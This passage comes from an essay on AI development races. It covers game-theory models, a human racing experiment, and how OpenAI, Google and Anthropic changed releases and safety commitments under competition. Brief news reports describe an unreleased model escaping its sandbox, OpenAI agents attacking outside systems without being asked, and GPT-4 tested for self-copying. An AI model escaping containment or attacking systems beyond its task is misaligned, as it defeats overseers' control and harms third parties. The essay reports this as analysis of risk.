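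This suggests that race pressure causes most of the danger, but much of that result follows from Gan's choice of *κ*. He set it so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, so the contest accounts for whatever speed the other two reasons do not. The contest's share also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but the contest accounts for only 39 per cent if each laboratory first counts all the danger from its own research.

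The laboratories in this model also earn nothing from customers along the way. A real developer without rivals would still want sales and might have patients waiting for new medicines, so it would probably hurry more than Gan's lone laboratory.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a less comforting result about monopolies in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms advance a technology that becomes more dangerous as it improves, and each can stop for good at any time. Once both have stopped, no new risk arises and they keep earning profits. A firm keeps going as long as its profits grow faster, in percentage terms, than the danger.

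Even a firm whose rival never starts will advance up to some point, because better technology earns more. Fudenberg and Koh prove that competing firms never stop earlier than such a monopolist would. If the competing firms see each other's decisions immediately, they can go only a limited distance past the monopolist's stopping point.

With the values from one of their charts, their formulas give a 22 per cent chance of disaster when speed wins no market share. A firm whose rival is stuck at the start accepts a 44 per cent chance, and two firms level with each other accept 78 per cent. The numbers are arbitrary, but a large part of the risk remains even without a rival.

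### When a lead makes the leader less careful

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead never makes the leader less safe, but in later models it can. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the danger grows as the most capable AI gets ahead of that research. Firms can slow down, pause and start again. A leader can hold back until the follower catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research allows.

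A leader that holds back loses its advantage, so it holds back only if doing so leads to lasting restraint. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader expects the rival to race whatever happens. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, its payoff is about 1.5 per cent lower than if it races from the start, and that small difference is enough to make it race. With the same lead, it holds back if it expects the rival to slow down too after catching up.

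Whether restraint is possible depends on the level of danger:

- At low danger, racing pays better than joint restraint and the firms race.
- At intermediate danger, both firms would do better by slowing down together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- At high danger, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so constant racing by both cannot last.

The intermediate case is close to Jervis's stag hunt, in which hunters desert only because they doubt one another. The further behind the follower falls, the less attractive restraint becomes to the leader, who has a larger advantage to give up. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing and accepts the danger rather than wait for the research to catch up.

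A leader may also race because it is sure of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that either pause completely or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If they know exactly what capability superintelligence requires, a confident front-runner may race. Uncertainty about that requirement makes racing less tempting, because neither side can be sure of winning.

A lead can therefore give the leader time for safety work or tempt it to press on and win. Gan's work on deadlines also treats a lead as time for safety, but limits the delay to one year, because the AI Futures Project estimated that the closest rival would need about that long to catch up if the leading country stopped.

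### Information about who has stopped

The later models also reverse the earlier finding on information. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops wants its rival to notice and stop as well. If the rival takes too long to notice, it keeps advancing and gaining customers while the danger grows. Each firm may then do best by never stopping, which makes disaster certain.

An agreement to stop early can collapse when firms become able to detect more quickly that a rival has stopped. A firm that is only fairly confident its rival is rational may prefer to wait for that confirmation and gain a little ground in the meantime, so both firms wait. Still faster detection restores the agreement, because a firm that stops first no longer loses much.

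*Cooperating against Catastrophe* applies this to models that companies use internally before release. The longer a company can hide a new model, the larger the lead it can build before others respond. When the danger is intermediate, companies can keep to a safe pace only if this hidden period is short enough.

Gan considers a more drastic form of openness, in which every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings on capabilities. Nobody can then get ahead, so the race ends and the laboratories slow to the pace set by the common rule. He notes that real releases come late, leave out private research and help foreign rivals.

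These results are compatible with those of 2013 because they concern different information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose only once, so they cannot reward restraint. In the later models, firms learn whether a rival is holding back and can respond. Bohr's 1944 appeal for openness did not yet offer a way to learn whether a rival was holding back.

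### An experiment with human players

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported on 338 online participants from 172 pairs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology. The game resembles the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where developers who ignore safety move faster but bear the risk themselves.

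In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe:

- Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps.
- Unsafe also earned more in the round itself. Against a Safe opponent it paid 2.4 points instead of 1, and against an Unsafe opponent 2 instead of 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round, which gives an average of nine.
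- The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.
- A winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a separate task, did not predict their choices.

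The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe in one of the nine rounds. That player's chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, even when the maximum is 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han also analysed 2,888 choices from the second round onwards and found that the opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of a player's choice. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

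The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates instead link a larger lead to slightly more Unsafe play.

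The researchers present these patterns as exploratory and warn against reading them as causal. A player's position depends on earlier choices, so the effect of being behind is hard to separate from the effect of the habits that put the player there. The game was also short, and its risks fell only on the player who took them, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

The experiment cannot show what happens when a rival disappears, because every participant had one throughout. Unsafe also paid more in every round whatever the rival did, so participants had a reason to choose it apart from the race. A further treatment could keep the same payments and risks but tell some players halfway through that their rival had dropped out. If those players went on choosing Unsafe as often as before, the rival could not be the reason for their choices.

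## 2015 to 2026: AI companies before and after they had close rivals

Researchers cannot take away an AI company's rivals to see whether it slows down, but they can get some idea of how close rivals affect a company by comparing what AI companies did before and after they had them. Until late 2022, the few laboratories building large language models, which are programs trained to predict text, released their best systems slowly or not at all. Then OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT became a mass product, and within months several companies were offering competing chatbots. The comparison is rough because the models also became far more useful and far more expensive to build over the same years.

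### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

AI companies had rivals in the earlier period too, but those rivals were far from building AGI. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed to build it. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did. If so, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He also asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

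Altman and Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015. They feared what would happen if Google alone built AGI, much as Szilard had feared in 1939 what would happen if Germany alone built an atomic bomb, and like him they responded by starting a project of their own. Google's DeepMind was an actual rival, since it was openly trying to build AGI, but nobody was near success. Fear of Google therefore helped bring about OpenAI's founding but did little to hurry its daily work. OpenAI had no product, and its founders said it would be free of any need to make money.

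### The promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared the late stages of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

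In the terms of the 2013 racing model, OpenAI's promise in its 2018 charter declared almost no enmity towards a careful competitor. A company that kept this promise would leave the race when it was most dangerous. But OpenAI would have judged for itself whether the other project was careful enough, and the promise required nothing of it in 2018 because no project was close to building AGI. OpenAI also committed in the charter to staying at the cutting edge, arguing that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

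OpenAI's promise to step aside lasted about eight years. In February 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented the promise as a safeguard, along with a cap on shareholders' returns meant to reduce the incentive to release something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured its business in October 2025. In April 2026 it issued new principles that left out the promise, Euronews (2026) reported. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* notes that the new text gives much more weight to economic benefits.

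OpenAI's mission statement changed in the same direction. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) reports that the version in the company's 2024 tax filing no longer mentioned safety or freedom from the need for financial returns. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the removal of the word "safely" with the change to a for-profit company.

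OpenAI thus dropped the promise around the time when keeping it might have required a real sacrifice. Close competition is one explanation. Another is that investors had not funded OpenAI to help another developer. Altman gave a third in April 2026, when he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. This belief is a reason not to merge the leading projects, though it is also convenient for Altman, who runs one of them.

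### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent English, but declined to release the full version because its staff were worried about fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI released a small version first and looked for signs of misuse before releasing each larger one. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

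| Date in 2019 | Largest version available |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (full version) |

By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers had objected from the start that the danger was exaggerated and that the refusal was good publicity. Both complaints have some merit, but OpenAI did give up some academic credit, which in this field depends on releasing work that others can check.

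OpenAI gave up little else by delaying, because nobody was waiting to pay for GPT-2 and no competitor was taking customers in the meantime. The delay also depended on nobody else releasing an equivalent model. In August two graduate students from Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they said had taken about $50,000 of computing, and after that holding back the original protected very little.

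OpenAI's position had already begun to change. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investment, and in July Microsoft put in $1 billion. When OpenAI built the much larger GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and sold access. This let it both cut off abusive users and charge the others, so secrecy after 2020 is poor evidence of restraint.

### The chatbots that stayed inside

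Google showed its conversational model LaMDA to the public in May 2021 but did not let people use it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2023 that two of the engineers behind Google's chatbots, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had spent years pressing for a release. Executives turned them down, at least once because the system did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. Both men left in 2021 to found a chatbot company. In August 2022 Google let small groups try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations.

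Google's caution had commercial reasons as well. Search advertising brought in more than half of its parent company's revenue, and a chatbot that answered questions directly would give people less reason to click on ads. The chatbot's mistakes could also harm Google's reputation. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively.

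The economist Kenneth Arrow described this kind of reluctance in 1962. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year and a new product would raise that to 120. The monopolist would gain only 20 from launching it, while a newcomer with no existing earnings to lose would gain everything it earned from the product. A company with no close rival can therefore have a financial reason to move slowly. But if it expects a newcomer to launch the product anyway, holding back no longer protects the 100.

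Anthropic held back a chatbot for a different reason. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement of March 2023, that it did not want to speed up progress in the field, and that it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. A small company with little computing power might have waited anyway. But Anthropic claimed to be careful while it was ahead and to have less reason for care once others had caught up, which implies that a rival's release removes the harm of one's own.

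### Eight months with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said in the accompanying safety report that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. More than fifty outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and one group tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help, and found that it could not.

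OpenAI also worried that launching GPT-4 would make other companies hurry, and gave this "acceleration risk" as one reason for taking so long. It asked expert forecasters how to reduce the risk, and their suggestions included waiting another six months and publicising the model less. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. By the time it launched GPT-4, Microsoft had already put the model into its search engine, Bing, where users had been chatting with it under another name since early February.

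OpenAI's months of testing GPT-4 before release are the best case of restraint from the period, since the company had a finished product that customers would have bought. The delay also benefited OpenAI, because the same work made GPT-4 more accurate and more pleasant to use. About half of the testing took place after ChatGPT had made the competition public. Evidently, a company can test for months while rivals try to catch up if it believes it is well ahead.

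In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That is plausible for routine tests, but it does not address abilities that people find only by using a model for a long time.

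### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. It ran on an older model, and most of the staff expected it to get little attention. According to the *New York Times*, managers had ordered the launch about two weeks earlier, partly to get feedback from users and partly because they feared that a competitor would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. The launch that started the commercial race was therefore partly a response to a feared competitor. Anthropic had a chatbot at the time but was withholding it.

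ChatGPT gained a million users in five days and, by one bank's estimate, 100 million within about two months. The other companies reacted quickly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2022 | The *New York Times* reports that Google's management has declared a "code red" |
| 20 January 2023 | The same paper describes Google slides with plans for more than 20 AI products that year |
| 6 February | Google announces Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA |
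| 7 February | Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to testers |
| 14 March | OpenAI launches GPT-4 and Anthropic launches Claude |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain |

The January slides are the most useful of these documents because in them Google wrote down that it was accepting more risk, shortly after a competitor's success. It said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in releasing AI. It also set up a "green lane", a faster route through its reviews for unfair or harmful behaviour.

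Google showed LaMDA eighteen months before ChatGPT launched, but did not release it to the general public in that time. It announced its chatbot Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. The *New York Times* reported that in March 2023 two Google reviewers recommended against releasing Bard because they thought its answers were inaccurate and dangerous, and that the head of their group altered their assessment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions, and that the decision was not the reviewers' to make because Bard was only an experiment.

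At Microsoft, the technology executive Sam Schillace told colleagues it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things they could fix later. Soon afterward, in February, the company's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges.

Google seems to have changed its mind mainly because of race pressure, since Bard ran on the technology that the company had judged unready. But ChatGPT also showed that a great many people wanted a chatbot and would forgive one that made things up. A company with no fear of OpenAI might have learned the same from a successful trial of its own, but it would have had no reason to announce the product within ten weeks.

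### Safeguards that depend on competitors

By 2025 most frontier developers had safety frameworks, and several had written their competitors into them. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI revised its own, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It promised to take four steps if it did so:

- confirm that the risks in the world had really changed;
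- announce the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The clause was included because safeguards on one model do little good if a criminal can get the same help from another. The first condition, which committed OpenAI to checking what its rivals were doing, is also better than anything the Manhattan Project had, since Compton in 1942 assumed what Germany was doing.

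This reasoning becomes weaker when several companies use it. If the first unprotected model raised the yearly chance of a serious attack by two percentage points, and each later one added only half a point because attackers already had a tool, every company that followed could truthfully say that it added little. Yet four such companies would together double the added risk. These numbers are invented, but any clause that compares one company's contribution with the existing danger has this weakness. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also complained that in the revision the company had stopped requiring tests of some customised versions of its models and had left this off its list of changes.

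Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The 2023 version already allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state, and a footnote added in October 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones.

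On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer contained the general commitment to pause. The new version replaced a fixed trigger with published risk reports, a plan of safety goals and outside review. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. *TIME* reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development if its leaders both thought it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

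Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member said the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. In a statement that Firstpost reprinted in part, Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

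Anthropic had a serious argument that a careful developer that stops while careless ones continue loses its influence over the field and may leave the world no safer. But that situation was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's promises were worth anything, and asked why any other company should try to keep such a rule if the one best known for safety could not. The damage could extend to government regulation, because lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on frameworks like Anthropic's for their own rules, according to GovAI.

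In the version of the promise that *TIME* described, Anthropic would slow down only if it were in the lead. This follows the 2013 racing model, in which a leader can take full safety precautions only if its lead is large enough. But a company decides for itself whether it is in the lead, and a lead of a few months is easy to dispute.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a system. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also describes the pause as a response to concerns about security and alignment (the effort to make a model do what its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*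 (Lotz, 2026) dates the pause to September, but Heath reported it on 18 August.

OpenAI slowed its training but still launched another model, GPT-6 Astra, around the beginning of September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman then told staff he was considering a voluntary pause together with rival laboratories. Demand for Astra had meanwhile left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A pause in training could free some computers to serve customers, so safety may have been only one of the reasons for considering it.

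On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei argued for this because AI was now doing much of the work of building better AI, and progress had accelerated since the summer. He had also been alarmed by an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He thought every frontier developer should behave as if the incident had happened to it.

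Staff were leaving over the same worries. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) notes that Amodei's essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee resigned. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), the employee was the researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Companies compete for researchers as well as customers, so resignations can push them towards caution.

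Anthropic acted on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists what it did:

- It postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, or later if safety work was not far enough along.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.
- It began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months.
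- It undertook to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on its successors.

Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, Anthropic was prepared to give up nearly half of a typical lead. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports his estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

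These decisions are striking because Anthropic had said nine months earlier that it made little sense to bind itself alone. They are still compatible with that statement, since Anthropic could end the delay whenever it liked, its main competitor had slowed down first, and Anthropic was probably in the lead. In September, Karpf (2026), who studies how technology executives write about the future, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the man asking everyone to slow down was winning. If all the companies slow down equally, the leader keeps its place.

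Google does not seem to have joined in. The day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind attributed the latest advance in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

The waiting period roughly indicates how much competition limits Anthropic's caution. The company adopted a 14-day wait for itself but wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. It would accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too. Some of the gap may have other causes, since Amodei called the 14 days an experiment that might grow longer. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also acknowledged that it expected its figures on automated research, oversight and computing power to change if the laboratories coordinated.

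Outsiders cannot always tell whether a developer is holding a model back. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described an unreleased system called Model 2. It scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's own researchers, against 50.3 per cent for the released Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* suggests that Anthropic may have built Model 2 only for internal work, found it too dangerous to release, or feared that it would help competitors. Only the second reason would be restraint for safety. A company that speeds up its own research with a model its rivals cannot see might even lengthen its lead, which is the danger that Fudenberg and Koh found in hidden models.

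### Looking for a common limit

Companies that want to slow down together must be able to compare their progress. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to do this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the company's figures for pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale.

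Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. None would cross a limit until people could better understand and monitor AI, for example by inventing a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He expected further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity fell to about 0.68–0.7. He admitted that competitors could tell from the figures how far along OpenAI was, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

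Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in return. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with equal loss can differ greatly in what they can do.

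The figures are also hard to compare because companies differ in how they split text into tokens, the pieces that models read. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one splits the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, and the second model appears much closer to the limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

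Computing power is no easier to use as a yardstick. Kaplan wrote that recent progress has come more from better methods than from larger computers, and that public estimates of the computing power used to train Anthropic's models have usually been too high. A competitor that judged Anthropic by the size of its data centres could easily misjudge its position, whereas an intelligence officer in the 1940s could at least look for enormous factories.

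The exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan is a small example of what Bohr wanted in 1944. Rivals told each other something useful about their progress in the hope of agreeing on restraint. Neither company has yet accepted a particular limit, and Anthropic remains secretive about much else. It invited METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, to examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's explanation was that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers could not check them properly.

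### What would still push a developer with no rival

The simplest pressure is revenue. People pay for better models, and OpenAI had to turn subscribers away in September 2026. A sole supplier would want that money too, although it could make customers wait without losing them. The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and wrote in the *New York Times* that the company was building an economic engine with strong incentives to override its own rules. Advertisers would create those incentives even if ChatGPT had no competitor. However, Google's experience with LaMDA shows that protecting existing revenue can also be a reason for delay.

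Investors expect growth, but they don't always demand speed. Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest public share sale on record. Karpf describes the industry as a race for market share and investors' cash, and even investors in a monopoly would care when it paid out. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. One day's price is weak evidence, especially as the shares had dropped below their original price the week before, but shareholders did not treat the delay as a disaster.

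AI companies need investors in large part because computing is expensive. OpenAI gave up being a pure nonprofit in 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computers, far more than it could raise in donations. Once a company has bought computers, leaving them idle wastes money whatever other companies do. If chips cost $10 billion and last five years, each idle month wastes about $170 million. Part of this pressure to keep going comes from earlier racing, since a developer without rivals could have bought fewer chips. Groves faced similar pressure from the Manhattan Project's factories after the reason for building them had faded.

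The heads of the companies talk more about medicine and science. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who believes this has a reason to hurry even without rivals, like the lone developer in the earlier example, who took risks once delay became harmful enough.

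*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives these benefits as one reason against stopping altogether, and the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as another. Only the second reason depends on a rival. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also give both kinds of reason. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, citing discoveries and treatments as well as national security.

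Amodei has a separate argument for why his own company should lead, which his hope for cures does not explain. He calls it the "race to the top". He says a successful and careful company makes its competitors copy its safety practices, because they want the same recruits and customers. He concedes that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic thereby makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the safety practices it wants others to copy are still badly inadequate. Amodei also says the method works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading, which weakens the case for staying in front.

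Researchers can pursue a dangerous technology out of curiosity, even without a rival. In 2015 the *New Yorker* reported a conversation in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, said he expected governments to misuse AI. Asked why he continued his research, he answered that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too *sweet*". He was echoing Oppenheimer's remark about the hydrogen bomb. By 2023, when he left Google to speak freely about the dangers, he no longer gave that answer. Curiosity was also the most common reason that colleagues gave Rotblat for staying at Los Alamos.

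Ambition is harder to document because few people admit to it, but OpenAI's founders accused one another of it in writing. In September 2017, during negotiations over who would control a new for-profit company, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship, and that the structure he wanted could let him become a dictator. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk left the board the following February. The dispute took place five years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had nothing to sell and its nearest competitor was no closer to AGI.

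People who leave these companies do not always blame competitors. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions, and that there was constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not say where the pressure came from. Competition is the easiest of the motives to overstate, because an executive who has to explain shorter testing or a weaker commitment can always point to a rival.

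## 2024 to 2026: the call for an AI Manhattan Project and the race with China

American executives and officials who want faster AI development most often name China as the rival. Since 2024, some of them have called for a national crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project, funded and directed by the government. Opponents think such a program would create much of the danger its supporters want to avert.

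### Aschenbrenner's case for a sprint

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that studied how to control superintelligence, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, starts with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent machines to do decades of weapons research in a few years. He thinks a country that had them a year or more before its rival could therefore win just as easily, and could even destroy the rival's nuclear submarines and missile launchers before they fired.

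Aschenbrenner conceded that China was behind in 2024, but he thought it could build power stations faster than the United States and steal the methods of American laboratories, whose security he considered very poor. He expected progress in AI to make the Chinese government take the technology seriously, much as it would the American government. This is mirror-imaging, as was Compton's reasoning about Germany in 1942. Aschenbrenner was franker than Compton about what he did not know. He wrote that he could not tell what China's leaders intended, but that the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort anyway.

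Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for the sake of safety. He argued that a developer whose AI was rapidly improving itself might need to stop for six months to make sure it could still control its systems. A country with a two-year lead could stop and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would almost certainly keep racing. The 2013 racing model gives a similar result. Once China could see that it had lost, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits.

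He thought any earlier treaty would collapse. Arms control worked in the 1980s because the Americans and Soviets each had thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a lead of a few months in superintelligence were decisive, a country that cheated could gain everything.

In *IV. The Project*, another essay in the series, he forecast that the government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected a slow start like that of the Uranium Committee, which gave Fermi only $6,000. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that his technical forecasts have held up better than his political ones. In December 2026 the leading companies were still competing with one another,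 though his deadline had not yet passed.

Aschenbrenner presented the project mainly as a prediction, but also called it the only sane option. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such a prediction helps bring about what it describes. A government told that a race is inevitable will prepare for one, and its rival will see the preparations. The objection describes a security dilemma and does not depend on whether Aschenbrenner was right about the technology.

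### The commission's proposal and the Genesis Mission

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission brought the idea to Congress in November 2024. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission asked for long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the defence secretary to give their supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders ahead of others. It defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most developers call superintelligence.

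All twelve commissioners approved the report. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in The Obsolete Newsletter, called the evidence for a militarised race "threadbare". The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's statement that the United States and China were "neck and neck", but that statement was about critical technologies in general. The commissioner Jacob Helberg argued from history, telling Reuters in a remark quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes* that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power. He may be right about the advantage of being first, but neither his remark nor the commission's statement shows that China was trying to gain it.

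President Trump took up the comparison a year later. His order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), says America is in a race for dominance in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But it does not mention AGI or name a rival country. The order tells the Department of Energy to connect government supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on them and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show the system working on one of them, if Congress provided the money.

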